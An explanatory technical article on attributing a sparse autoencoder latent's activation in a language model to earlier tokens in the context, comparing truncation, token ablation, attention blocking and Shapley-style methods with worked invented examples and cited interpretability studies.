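# Attributing a sparse autoencoder latent's activation to earlier tokens in the context

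## What it means to ask which earlier tokens made a latent fire

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every layer it holds one vector for each token. Researchers train a separate network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each vector as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each unit of that dictionary is called a latent, or a "feature" in many papers. A latent's output on a token is its activation. The activation is zero on most tokens, and the latent fires when it is above zero. Researchers usually look at texts on which a latent fires strongly and give it a label such as "climate change" or "Golden Gate Bridge".

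A latent fires at one token position, called the target position. The cause may be the token there (the current token), a token many sentences earlier, or both together, and the activation is a single number that doesn't distinguish these cases. Attributing the activation means working out how much each candidate cause, or source token, contributed to it in a given text.

### How an earlier token reaches a later position

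The residual stream is the vector that a model holds at one position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a running sum that starts as the embedding of the token at that position and grows as each layer adds its output. Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers work within one position, while attention layers move information between positions (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*).

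An attention layer consists of several heads working in parallel. For a target position i, each head does the following:

1. It multiplies the residual stream at every position j by a matrix, which gives a value vector v_j.
2. It adds up the value vectors, each multiplied by an attention weight A_ij. The weights for one target position are positive and sum to one.
3. It multiplies the total by an output matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at i.

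In models that generate text from left to right, a causal mask sets the attention weight A_ij to zero for every position j after i, so a token can only receive information from itself and earlier tokens. Attention is the only way information moves between positions. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has no attention layers, which can only use the present token to predict the next one. If a latent at "bank" depends on a "river" ten words earlier, at least one attention head carried information forward.

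Information from an earlier token can reach the latent in several steps. A head in an early layer may copy information about "muddy" into the residual stream at "river", and a head in a later layer may copy information about both words to "bank". Crediting the position of "river" is therefore not quite the same as crediting the token "river", because the vector at that position also holds information about "muddy".

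An earlier token can also affect a latent without supplying any content, by changing how much attention other tokens receive. The attention weights depend on the text and sum to one, so a token that draws more attention leaves less for the others. Many attribution methods ignore this effect by freezing attention, treating the weights from the real run as constants. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) builds its graphs of active latents this way, and acknowledges that they account for the information that flowed from one position to another but not for why the model moved it.

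### The encoder, the pre-activation and the activation

The autoencoder takes the residual stream x at the target position and computes, for each latent,

z = w · (x − b_dec) + b_enc

Here z is the pre-activation, w is the latent's encoder direction, b_dec is the decoder's bias vector, b_enc is the latent's own bias, and the dot means multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding the products. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) subtracts the decoder bias first, as in this formula, while *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) does not. Either convention works, because w · b_dec is a fixed number that b_enc can absorb, but code that applies one convention to an autoencoder trained with the other will give wrong values.

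A second step turns z into the activation, and three versions are common. ReLU sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. JumpReLU gives each latent a positive threshold and sets the activation to z above that threshold and to zero below it. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduced JumpReLU for language-model autoencoders, and *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses it for Alibaba's Qwen3 models. TopK keeps the k largest values among all the latents at that position and sets the rest to zero.

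An example with invented numbers will serve from here on. A latent fires on "bank" in the phrase "muddy river bank". Suppose its pre-activation splits into

z = 1.0 (bank) + 3.0 (river) + 1.5 (muddy) − 2.0 (bias) = 3.5

where the last term gathers both biases. Suppose also that neutral filler words, which contribute nothing, can replace any of the three tokens without disturbing the other contributions. The latent then behaves as follows, first with ReLU and then with a JumpReLU threshold of 2.2.

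| Tokens kept | z | Activation, ReLU | Activation, JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| muddy, river, bank | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| river, bank | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| muddy, bank | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| muddy, river | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| bank | −1.0 | 0 | 0 |

The pre-activation z is usually a better quantity to attribute than the activation, as the JumpReLU column shows. Removing either "muddy" or "river" takes the activation from 3.5 to zero, so the two words look equally important, although one contributed twice as much as the other. The pre-activation preserves this difference, and it has a usable gradient everywhere, whereas the activation's gradient is zero below the threshold. With TopK, a change in the context can also push this latent out of the top k by raising another latent's value, even if this latent's own z doesn't change.

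The other reason is that the dot product with w is linear, so any way of splitting x into parts splits z into parts that add up. Ameisen and colleagues rely on this in their work with a relative of the sparse autoencoder that replaces the model's MLP layers. Once they freeze attention and the normalisation factors, each latent's pre-activation is exactly the sum of the contributions from earlier layers at the same or earlier positions. The activation can't generally be split this way, but it determines whether the latent fires, and recording both takes little extra work.

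### Where a latent fires and what made it fire

Researchers usually inspect a latent by listing the texts that activate it most and colouring the tokens. In the lists that Templeton and colleagues publish, each token's colour shows how strongly the latent activates there. For the invented latent above, "bank" would be coloured, and a reader would probably label it as a latent for banks, even though "bank" supplied 1.0 of the 3.5 and would not make the latent fire on its own.

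*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024) describes a latent that fires on the second "black" in a text where "blackboard" appears earlier, at a point where the model could well predict "board" again. When the latent's pre-activation is split by source position, a procedure the paper calls direct feature attribution, the contribution comes from the earlier "board". The latent fires on the second occurrence of any token that was followed by "board" the first time.

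Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DePass*, give numbers for a latent in the model LLaMA-3.1-8B with the label "climate change and its associated impacts". Their test passage contains the phrase "climate change" and, twenty-one tokens after "climate", the word "environmental". The latent fires on all three words:

| Target position | Activation | Supplied by "climate" | Supplied by the current token |
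|---|---|---|---|
| climate | 35.3 | 26.9 | 26.9 (the same token) |
| change | 15.7 | 16.5 | 0.56 |
| environmental | 7.5 | 9.4 | −0.66 |

The same latent in the same passage thus responds to the current token at the first position and almost wholly to an earlier token at the other two. At "environmental", the current token's contribution is slightly negative. In another of Hong and colleagues' cases, the contributions are mixed. An "economic topics" latent fires on "economic" with an activation of 15.1, of which 4.9 comes from the word itself and 5.9 from "economics" in the previous sentence. These figures depend on the method's rules, which freeze attention and divide each MLP neuron's output among the source tokens by a formula that the team chose. The figures are calculated contributions, and the team did not delete "climate" to check whether the latent stopped firing.

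The best count of how often a latent fires in one place because of something in another comes from image models. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, examined the first 100 latents at each layer of a CLIP image encoder and compared the patches where each latent fired with the patches that an attribution method identified as the cause. The two almost always agreed in the early layers, but at layer 22 they disagreed for about 14% of the latents. One latent, which the team named "Despair", was most active on a piece of background floor, while the attribution method identified spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. Adding patches to a blank image in order of attribution restored the activations better than adding them in order of activation, which supports the attributions. The 14% figure should not be applied to text, since the team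 sorted the latents by eye and image patches can attend in every direction. The mechanism is the same, though, and Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, make the same complaint about language models, that top examples show the contexts in which a latent activates without establishing which inputs drive it.

The coloured token is often the cause of the activation. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) reports that 76% of the latents in one GPT-2 dictionary can activate from a single token alone, but the list of top examples doesn't show which latents those are.

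### Necessary, sufficient, or a share of the sum

"Which token made the latent fire?" can mean three things, and in the "muddy river bank" example they have different answers.

A source token is necessary if the latent stops firing without it. With ReLU, no single token in the example is necessary, because even removing "river" leaves an activation of 0.5. When Gao and colleagues search for the shortest stretch of text that still activates a latent, they require at least half of the original activation, which is 1.75 in this example. By this stricter standard, "river" is necessary and the other two words are not.

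A set of tokens is sufficient if the latent still fires when all the other tokens are removed. "River bank" is sufficient by the half-strength standard, with an activation of 2.0. "Muddy river" followed by a neutral word is also sufficient, with 2.5, so "bank", the token the latent fires on, is not necessary. "River" is necessary but not sufficient, because alone it gives only 3.0 − 2.0 = 1.0.

A token's share is the amount it contributes to the sum, which is 3.0 for "river". The percentage depends on which total is used. "River" supplies 86% of the final value of 3.5, but on that scale the three words add up to 157%, because the bias subtracts 57%. It supplies 55% of the positive contributions, which total 5.5. Reporting the raw contributions together with the bias avoids this ambiguity.

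The three differ much more in real text. If a passage names the river twice, either mention may be sufficient, so neither is necessary, and deleting one may barely change the activation even though both would contribute to a sum. In the example, the contributions match the table of deletions only by stipulation. In a real model, deleting "river" changes the attention weights and everything the MLP layers compute from the result, so the measured fall in z can be larger or smaller than 3.0.

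### The two directions of attribution

In the literature, "latent attribution" often refers to the opposite problem of finding how much a latent contributed to what the model wrote. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) use the term this way in an OpenAI post, *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, where they look for the latents behind harmful completions. They take the gradient of the completion's loss with respect to the model's internal vector, project it onto a latent's decoder direction, and multiply by the difference between the vector's component along that direction and its average. The product estimates how much removing the latent's contribution would change the loss. They use an estimate because measuring the change properly takes a separate forward pass for every latent, and their autoencoder typically has two million. *Beyond Input Activations*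 (2025) also searches for the latents with the most influence on the generated text.

Tracing a latent's activation to earlier tokens also uses gradients, but here we differentiate the activation z and follow the gradient back from the encoder into the context. *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability* (2026) does this with the chain rule, multiplying the derivative of the latent with respect to the model's internal vector by the derivative of that vector with respect to the input embeddings. The tokens that activate a latent can be unrelated to the latent's effect on the output. "River" may strongly activate a latent that has almost no effect on the next word.

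*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) compares a latent's encoder direction with the token embeddings to find the tokens that tend to activate it, and its decoder direction with the output vocabulary to find the tokens it promotes. Both comparisons use only the weights, so they cannot show what happened in a given text. The comparison with raw embeddings also misses any information that attention brought in from earlier positions.

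One result from the output direction gives reason for caution in both directions. Xie and Al-Moubayed scored latents in GPT-2 Small with three attribution methods, including integrated gradients (which averages the gradient along a path from a baseline input to the real one). The methods' rankings correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, but they agreed poorly with the measured effects of switching latents off or turning them up. Matching estimates may share an error, so it matters whether a method changes the text and measures the result or calculates an estimate from the original run.

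Calculation is popular because it is fast. Hong and colleagues needed 321 seconds to ablate the neurons of one MLP layer in LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, but only 7 seconds to calculate those neurons' contributions by decomposition. For source tokens, the time saved depends on the length of the text, since ablation needs a new run for every token or group of tokens.

| Method | What it changes | What it costs | Which question it answers |
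|---|---|---|---|
| Truncating the context | Cuts off the start of the text | One forward pass per cut | Is the remaining text sufficient? |
| Context ablation | Removes, masks or replaces chosen source tokens | One forward pass per token or group | Is this token or group necessary? |
| Gradient times activation | Nothing in the text; takes the gradient of z on the original run | One forward and one backward pass for all source tokens | About how large is each token's share, judging by the effect of small changes? |
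| Tracing through attention | Nothing in the text; holds the attention weights constant | One forward pass and a few multiplications for a single layer; far more for a full attribution graph | How large is each source position's share, given where the heads attended? |

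## Truncating the context

Truncation is the easiest of the four methods to run. Cutting the text at many different points shows how far back the context must go for the latent to keep firing.

### The procedure

1. Run the model on the full text, and record the latent's pre-activation z and its activation at the target position. Drop everything after the target position, since the causal mask stops later tokens from affecting it.
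2. Keep only the last k tokens, ending with the current token, and start from k = 1. If the full run began with a special beginning-of-text token, put that token back in front.
3. Run the model on the shortened text, and record z and the activation at the last position.
4. Raise k by one and repeat until the whole text is back.
5. Plot both numbers against k. The minimal context is the smallest k at which the activation reaches a chosen share of its original value.

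Step 2 should cut the token list rather than the string. Many tokenizers encode a word differently when a space comes before it, so trimming the string and tokenizing it again can change the first token of the suffix, which is the target itself when k = 1.

In the "muddy river bank" example, z is −1.0 at k = 1, 2.0 at k = 2 and 3.5 at k = 3, so two words keep 57% of the activation. With a 50% threshold, the minimal context is two words, and the latent looks like one for river banks. With an 80% threshold, it is three words, and the description includes "muddy". Both answers are valid. With the JumpReLU threshold of 2.2, the latent is inactive at k = 2, so the minimal context is three words for any percentage we choose. The curve for z doesn't depend on any of these choices.

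The usual threshold is half the original activation, but this is only a convention. *Short-Context Dominance* (2025), which truncates the context in the same way to study next-token prediction, also uses a chosen cut-off. It looks for the shortest suffix from which the model still predicts the right token, with a probability more than 0.2 above the runner-up's. For a latent, it is safer to report the minimal context at two thresholds, such as 50% and 80% of the original activation. If the two contexts differ greatly in length, the activation builds up gradually over the text, which a single threshold would not show.

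### Neuron to Graph

The automated version of this test dates from 2023 and was built for individual neurons. Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *N2G*, set out the method in a short paper, and a longer one, *Neuron to Graph* (2023), applied it to every neuron in a six-layer language model. For each neuron, the team took the 20 training texts with the strongest activations, used half of them to build a description, and kept the other half to test it. The program works in four steps:

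1. **Pruning.** It finds the token with the highest activation and discards the rest of the text. It then adds tokens back on the left, one at a time, until the activation reaches at least half of its original value.
2. **Saliency.** It replaces each remaining token in turn with a padding token and computes an importance score, 1 − (activation after replacement ÷ original activation). A token whose replacement silences the neuron scores 1, and a token that makes no difference scores 0. (The longer paper prints this fraction upside down.)
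3. **Substitution.** A second language model, DistilBERT, proposes likely replacements for each important token. The program keeps the new texts that still produce at least half of the activation, which might show that "stream" works as well as "river".
4. **Graph building.** The program stores all the texts in a tree. The token that the neuron fires on comes first, and each branch runs backwards through the context. Important tokens keep their names, while the others become placeholders that match anything.

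The program can then use the tree to predict activations on new text by walking backwards from each token and looking for a matching branch. Merging repeated tokens turns the tree into a graph that a person can read.

On the "muddy river bank" text, pruning would stop at "river bank", the saliency step would give "river" a score of 1, and the graph would show "bank" preceded by "river". "Muddy" would not appear, although it supplied 1.5 of the 3.5, because the later steps use only the text that pruning keeps.

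Foote and colleagues scored the predictions with F1, which combines precision (the share of predicted firings that were real) and recall (the share of real firings that the graph predicted). Average F1 fell from 0.68 in the first layer to 0.37 in the last. A lookup table of the tokens that had activated the neuron, without their context, went from 0.53 to 0.27, so the context helped at every layer. A third method, which stored exact sequences, had a precision of 0.97 in the first layer but a recall of only 0.13. All the test texts came from the neuron's strongest activations, so these scores are little evidence of how well the methods predict weaker ones.

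The team also plotted activation against the amount of context. Averaged over 100 neurons per layer, the curves were smooth, and neurons in later layers needed more context. Curves for single neurons typically jumped. In a text about reptiles, one neuron's activation spiked wherever the context reached another "idae", the ending of names like "Gekkonidae". The average minimal context for a layer therefore doesn't describe how any one neuron behaves.

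### The same search on sparse autoencoder latents

In 2024, Gao and colleagues applied an improved version of Neuron to Graph to latents to check how precise their explanations were. They chose it mostly because it was cheap, whereas simulating activations with GPT-4 cost too much. For each latent, they took up to 16 activating texts, pruned them in the same way, and tested whether the token at each position could be replaced with a padding token. They also inserted a padding token at the front to see whether the pattern depended on its absolute position in the text.

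In GPT-2 small, latents were easier to describe this way when the autoencoder had more latents in total and allowed fewer to be active at once. Latents from earlier layers were also easier to describe. Switching from ReLU to TopK raised recall by more than half and lowered precision slightly. Results varied widely between latents. The graph for one example in the paper had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, while the graph for another had a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 0.05.

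These results are more informative about the autoencoders than about how far back a latent's relevant context extends. Gao and colleagues used texts of 64 tokens throughout, so no minimal context could be longer, and they concede that the method captures only "very simple patterns". A latent that fires on most tokens also scores well for trivial reasons.

Pruning the text until the latent stops firing is still useful, and it doesn't need a graph. The graph is more limited. It matches exact tokens, so it needs a separate branch for every way of expressing the same idea. It works for early layers but fails on abstract latents. Newer tools let a language model choose the contexts. In *From Input to Output* (2026), an agent found that a latent that hadn't responded to a scan of the vocabulary fired once "Despite" came first.

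### An "eye" latent in ASCII and SVG faces

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a latent in Claude Haiku 3.5 that fires on prose about eyes in several languages. It also fires on the eyes of a face drawn in ASCII characters, where each eye is just an @ sign, and on the eyes of a face in SVG, a format that describes pictures in code. The team removed all comments and labels that might have identified the picture or its parts.

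An @ sign on its own did not activate the latent. The team then looked for the least context that would activate it. In ASCII, two @ signs were enough when they followed the top two lines of the head, a single underscore and a forehead made with slashes. In SVG, one circle for the face was enough. The activation also varied with the number of characters in each ASCII line, the colour of the circles, and the width and height of the SVG picture.

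In a second test, the team supplied as much framing as possible, including the full face and a yellow fill, but moved the eyes above it. The activation disappeared. With the eyes first, the rest of the face comes after the target position, and the causal mask prevents it from affecting the activation there. This test is therefore another form of truncation, and it mostly confirms the first result.

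The team learned more by reordering a more complicated picture, an SVG drawing of a dog, which they studied with a Sonnet 4.5 base model. Four circles made up the eyes and pupils. When the team rearranged them, only the circle that moved above the dog's torso in the code lost its activation. In a dog drawn by a person, the nose came before the eyes in the code and activated no nose latents until the team moved it after them. The necessary context can be another part of the drawing, not just the outline a reader would think of first.

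Anthropic presents these results as preliminary, and they cover only a few drawings. The tests show that some framing is sufficient, but not how the model uses it. The team says it has not yet investigated how these latents come to fire.

### Losing the beginning-of-text token

The first position in a text behaves differently from the others. Attention heads with nothing useful to copy put much of their weight there, which researchers call an attention sink. In many models, the residual stream at that position also has a very large norm. Gao and colleagues found that in GPT-2 small the norm was more than ten times larger there than elsewhere, except in the early layers and the last one. In many models, a special beginning-of-text token normally occupies this position. If we cut it off, an ordinary token takes its place.

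At k = 1, the current token comes first, so even an ordinary word gets an outsized vector. This can keep a TopK latent at zero for reasons unrelated to context. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders that allow 64 active latents per token. On tokens with outsized vectors, the autoencoders for GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B used about 63 of the 64 to help rebuild the outsized component. With only one place left, a "bank" latent would probably show zero, and we would wrongly conclude that it needs earlier text. At k = 2, "bank" is in a normal position but "river" is first, so the information that heads copy from "river" may be quite different from what they copied in the full run.

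It isn't settled how much of this comes from the special token and how much from the position. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) swapped the beginning-of-text token with the 16th token. A sink formed at the token's new location, but one also remained at the first position, and in Llama-2-7B its measured strength there hardly changed (0.93 to 0.92). *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) reports that in models that always saw the token first in training, removing it at inference eliminated the sink and greatly reduced performance. These results may not conflict, because the experiments used different models and one moved the token while the other deleted it. Either way, a truncation test that drops the usual first token gives the model an abnormal input.

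As a control, every truncated run should start the same way as the full run. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) notes that open models are inconsistent in how they use the beginning-of-sequence token, so the experimenter needs to check the convention for each model and the one used when training the autoencoder. If a model doesn't use the token, a neutral word or a line break can fill the first position at every k.

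This fix is not always enough. When Delisle and Tan left out the first position, the share of variance along the outlier direction fell from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but it stayed at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B, so outsized vectors also occur later in the text. Recording the norm of x at the target position in every run takes almost no extra work, and a sudden jump is a reason to discard that cut.

### Shifting the target to a new position

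Truncation also changes the target token's position. If "bank" was the 60th token, keeping the last five tokens makes it the fifth, or the sixth with a beginning-of-text token in front.

The effect is easiest to see in GPT-2, which adds a learned vector for each position number to the token's embedding. An autoencoder trained at the very input of the model reads

x = e(token) + p(position)

so moving the same token from position t to position s changes the pre-activation by exactly w · (p(s) − p(t)). No attention layer has run yet, and no earlier token can have had any influence. Some latents in these layer-0 autoencoders are positional: they fire over a range of positions, with little regard for the token. Truncation can switch one of them off, and the curve will look just like that of a latent that depends on earlier text.

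Positional latents also occur deeper in the model. In layer 8 of GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found the same ones in every autoencoder they inspected. The most frequently active latent fires on about 40% of tokens and grows stronger later in the text. The second fires on about 35% and is stronger earlier in the text. The third fires on about 30% and responds to the first position, where its value is usually between 14.6 and 14.8. Shortening a text would weaken the first latent and strengthen the second, whatever words were cut. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) also reports latents that track the distance from the start of a paragraph or sentence, which is a reason to cut at sentence boundaries where possible.

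Most newer models use rotary position encodings, which represent the distance between tokens instead of numbering them from the start. *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (2025) observes that such encodings favour the same behaviour when every token's position shifts by the same amount. The problem is therefore smaller in these models, but the first position is still special, and a model can still compute roughly where a text began.

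In models with learned position vectors, keeping the original position numbers, so that "bank" remains number 60 in a five-token text, replaces one artefact with another. Sinha, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2022) found in *The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings* that such models performed noticeably worse on sentences that started from a non-zero position. It is better to measure the effect of the shift directly by inserting one neutral token after the beginning-of-text token in the shortened text, then five, then twenty, and recording z each time. If z changes about as much as it did when the real text was cut, the truncation result is not evidence about the effect of context. Replacing the earlier text instead of deleting it avoids the shift.

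### Activation that rises and falls with k

In the example so far, adding more context has only increased the latent's activation. Earlier text can also suppress a latent, in which case the curve rises and then falls as more context is included.

In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) found how this happens in GPT-2 small, using autoencoders trained on the outputs of single attention heads. One latent fires on the "com" at the end of a web address when "://" came earlier. If "twitter" also appears in the text, it draws attention away from "://", and the activation drops. In a truncation test, the latent would start firing once k was large enough to include "://", then weaken once k was large enough to include a "twitter" further back.

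To check the effect, the team prepended a suppressing token one to four times to texts that activated first-layer latents. The average activation fell further with each copy. It is unclear how common this is. The abstract reports such rules in over a quarter of latents even in the first layer, while the main results identify a candidate suppressor for most of the latents examined, using a test the team calls a rough estimate. Suppressors appeared in between 5% and 25% of the texts that matched a latent's main pattern. The paper also describes a latent whose activation tends to be higher when "games" appears several times, and a curve for that latent would rise in steps.

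Suppression makes the usual stopping rule unreliable. If the "muddy river bank" text began with a word that contributes −2.0, the full value of z would be 1.5, and half of that is 0.75. "River bank" passes with 2.0, which is 133% of the full activation, so a program that stops at the first success never reaches the suppressing word. A binary search over k can also fail, because it assumes that once the latent fires, it keeps firing.

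The control is to test every suffix length k up to the full context. The shortest length that passes the threshold and the length beyond which every suffix passes are both worth reporting if they differ. A share well above 100% of the full-context activation is a sign that something earlier in the text was suppressing the latent.

### A short suffix that hides earlier causes

A suffix can be sufficient even though earlier text also contributed to the activation. In the simplest case, a 50% threshold leaves out a contributing word like "muddy". Reporting z for both the minimal context and the full text shows how much of the activation is lost by truncating.

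Truncation is harder to interpret when the text contains "river" twice. Suppose the head attending from "bank" splits its attention equally between the two mentions, so that each contributes 1.5 to z. If we cut off the earlier mention, the head may shift all of that attention to the later one, which then contributes 3.0. The value of z stays at 3.5 and the curve is flat beyond the nearer "river", even though the earlier mention supplied half of the river's contribution in the original run.

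*Tokenized SAEs* measures the cosine similarity between GPT-2's normal hidden states and those computed from only the last n tokens. This doesn't show how much a particular latent depends on earlier tokens. One latent's direction is a small part of the vector, so the similarity can be high even when that latent has changed a great deal.

A flat curve therefore means that the distant text isn't needed while the nearby text is there. Replacing the nearby mention and keeping the distant one tests whether the distant mention could activate the latent by itself. Calculating how much the distant mention supplied in the original run requires the attention weights from that run.

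## Removing and replacing parts of the context

Context ablation can isolate a word in the middle of a text, which truncation can't do because it removes everything before a cut. We remove or replace one source token, leave the rest of the text unchanged, and measure the latent's activation at the target position again.

### Leave-one-out scores

The leave-one-out score of a source token s is the fall in the pre-activation when s is missing:

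score(s) = z(full text) − z(text without s)

In the "muddy river bank" example, z is 3.5. It falls to 0.5 when a neutral word replaces "river" and to 2.0 when one replaces "muddy", so "river" scores 3.0 and "muddy" scores 1.5. "Bank" scores 1.0. A negative score means the token was lowering z.

Most research on this test applies it to a model's output rather than its latents. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026), for instance, gives the same formula with the log-probability of the response in place of z. The saliency step in Neuron to Graph applies the same test to a neuron and divides the difference by the original activation.

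The formula leaves open what "without s" means, and the choice can change the score a great deal.

### Ways to remove a token

| Method | What stays the same | Question | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The other tokens | What would z be if the text had never contained this word? | Later tokens change position, and the sentence may stop making sense |
| Neutral filler | The other tokens and every position | What does this word add, compared with one that has little content? | The model may rarely have seen the filler in such a place |
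| Plausible substitute | The other tokens, every position and most of the grammar | What does this word add, compared with others that fit here? | The substitute may carry the same information |
| Mean or resampled vector | All the tokens, and all computation before the chosen layer | How much did this position matter from this layer on? | The new vector may match no real token, or may clash with the text |
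| Blocked attention | All the tokens and positions | How much did z depend on reading this position? | Attention moves to other tokens, or its weights stop summing to one |

Deletion is the easiest method to understand. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) use it in *ContextCite* to trace a model's response back to sentences in its prompt, but they warn that it can change the meaning of the remaining text. If a text mentions John, then Charlie, then "he", deleting the sentence about Charlie makes "he" refer to John. The activation of a latent that tracks who "he" is would then change for a reason that has little to do with the deleted sentence's own content. Deletion also moves the target to an earlier position, which causes the same position problems as truncation on a smaller scale.

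Replacing a token with a filler token, instead of deleting it, keeps later tokens in their original positions. Foote and colleagues use a padding token, but in many models' training data, padding never appears in the middle of a text. A common word such as "the" does appear there, though the resulting phrase may still be abnormal English, as in "muddy the bank". If two or three different fillers give similar scores, the result probably doesn't depend on the choice of filler.

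A second language model can propose substitutes that fit the sentence. Because it reads the words on both sides of the gap, its suggestions for "muddy ___ bank" may well start with "river" again, then close synonyms. Such synonyms are useful to Foote and colleagues, whose program looks for other words that activate the neuron. A leave-one-out score needs words that fit the gap but lack the meaning being tested. "Savings" fits before "bank", but it might suppress a latent for river banks, and the score would then combine the loss of "river" with the effect of "savings".

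Some replacements require changing several words together. If a text mentions Paris, France and the Seine, swapping only "Paris" leaves a contradiction. Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025), in *ContextBench*, met a similar problem when they searched for fluent texts that strongly activate 205 latents from Gemma and Llama models. Their search changed one token at a time and could get stuck, so they added a diffusion language model that fills many gaps at once. They froze the tokens that contributed most to the activation and rewrote the others. For attribution, we would instead freeze the rest of the text and rewrite the candidate cause.

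Graham and colleagues also check fluency with cross-entropy, a measure of how improbable the text is under a language model. They keep texts that score between 3 and 9, a range they chose to match human writing. On a small sample, the measure had a correlation of 0.94 with human ratings. Cross-entropy is also an easy check on ablated text. If it rises sharply after a replacement, part of the change in z may come from damage to the sentence.

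The fourth method replaces the residual stream vector at the source position, at a chosen layer, with either an average over many texts or the vector from a different text. By layer 10, earlier heads may already have copied information from "river" to "bank", and replacing the vector at "river" will not undo that. The score covers only what the position passes on from the chosen layer onwards. Repeating the test at several layers shows roughly where in the model the information moves to later positions. An average vector can be far from any vector the model normally computes, while a vector from another text is realistic on its own but may bring in that text's subject.

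### Blocking attention

The last method leaves the text intact and stops one position from attending to another. The usual way is to set the attention score for that pair to minus infinity before the softmax, which turns scores into weights. The blocked weight becomes zero, and the other weights increase so that they still sum to one.

This redistribution can distort the result. Suppose that a single head carries all the context in the running example. From "bank", it gives 60% of its attention to "river", 20% to "muddy" and 20% to "bank" itself, and only the first two affect z:

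- "river" contributes 0.6 × 5.0 = 3.0
- "muddy" contributes 0.2 × 7.5 = 1.5

If we block "river", the other two weights rise to 0.5 each. "Muddy" contributes 0.5 × 7.5 = 3.75, and z is 1.0 + 3.75 − 2.0 = 2.75. The score for "river" is only 0.75, although "river" contributed 3.0 in the original run.

We could instead set the weight to zero after the softmax and leave the other weights unchanged. Then z falls to 0.5 and "river" scores 3.0, but the head's weights sum to 0.4, which never happens in normal operation. The first version measures how z changes when attention to "river" is blocked and moves to other tokens. The second measures how much "river" contributed under the original attention pattern. Anyone reporting the score should state which version they used.

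The result also depends on which positions we block. If we stop only "bank" from attending to "river", a token between them may still attend to "river" and pass the information on. Blocking attention to "river" from every later position prevents this, and is close to deleting "river" without moving any tokens. The difference between the two scores is a rough estimate of how much of the information reached "bank" indirectly.

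In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) suppress each token in Llama-3.2-1B's attention scores by an adjustable amount between 0 and 1. They note that researchers have no agreed way to suppress tokens gradually. Their main result is a method that estimates every leave-one-out score with a number of evaluations that doesn't grow with the length of the text. The choice of suppression method affects this result because the accuracy guarantee holds only if the output changes smoothly enough as the suppression increases.

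### When either word is enough

Leave-one-out scores fail when two tokens supply the same information. Take a second invented text that contains both "river" and "stream" before "bank", and suppose that either word is enough to activate the latent. Let r and s be 1 when the word is present and 0 when it is absent. The context supplies

min(3, 3r + 3s)

"Bank" contributes 1.0, "river" and "stream" together contribute 3.0, and the bias contributes −2.0, so z is 2.0. Removing either "river" or "stream" leaves z at 2.0, because the other word still supplies the full 3.0. Removing both lowers z to −1.0, and the latent stops firing. The latent therefore depends on the context, even though each word scores zero when removed alone.

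Real documents often repeat the same fact, for example in a chart, a paragraph and a summary. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied questions about long documents, using those that a model had answered correctly and whose fact had at least one copy. For 41% to 56% of these questions, depending on the model, the answer survived when they masked only the annotated source but failed when they masked every annotated copy. Across the models, such cases made up 67% to 87% of the answers that failed when they masked every copy. The samples are small, at 25 to 32 questions for each of four models, and the study measured answers rather than latents.

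Removing copies together can also remove unrelated content. Yuan and colleagues found that masking every match for the key text reduced correct answers at least as much as masking their checked list of copies, but it covered three times the area, so some of its effect may have come from the unrelated content. They also point out that masking can't identify which copy the model read. In the invented text, "river" may have supplied all the information, while "stream" was only available as a replacement.

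Three methods can recover the shared cause:

1. **Pairs.** Remove two tokens at a time. "River" and "stream" have a joint score of 3.0, while their separate scores add up to zero. A joint score above the sum is a sign of redundancy. A text with n source tokens has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so it helps to start with repeated words and synonyms.
2. **Shapley values.** Start with both words missing, add them back in every possible order, and average what each word adds. If "river" comes first, it adds 3 and "stream" then adds nothing. In the other order the result is reversed, so each word gets 1.5.
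3. **Regression on random masks.** Remove many random sets of tokens, and fit a linear formula that predicts z from which tokens remain. This also gives 1.5 for each word.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. The values always add up to the total, here the context's 3.0. In an example from *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), three AI agents give the same perfect answer, worth 14 points. Leave-one-out gives each agent zero because the other two still have the answer, while the Shapley value splits the 14 points equally.

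The two words needn't be equally strong. If "river" alone supplies 3, "stream" alone supplies 2 and both together supply 3, their Shapley values are 2.0 and 1.0. *MaxShapley* (2025) gives a fast, exact way to calculate the values when the total is the maximum of the individual amounts. A real latent won't follow this rule exactly, so we usually have to measure the combinations.

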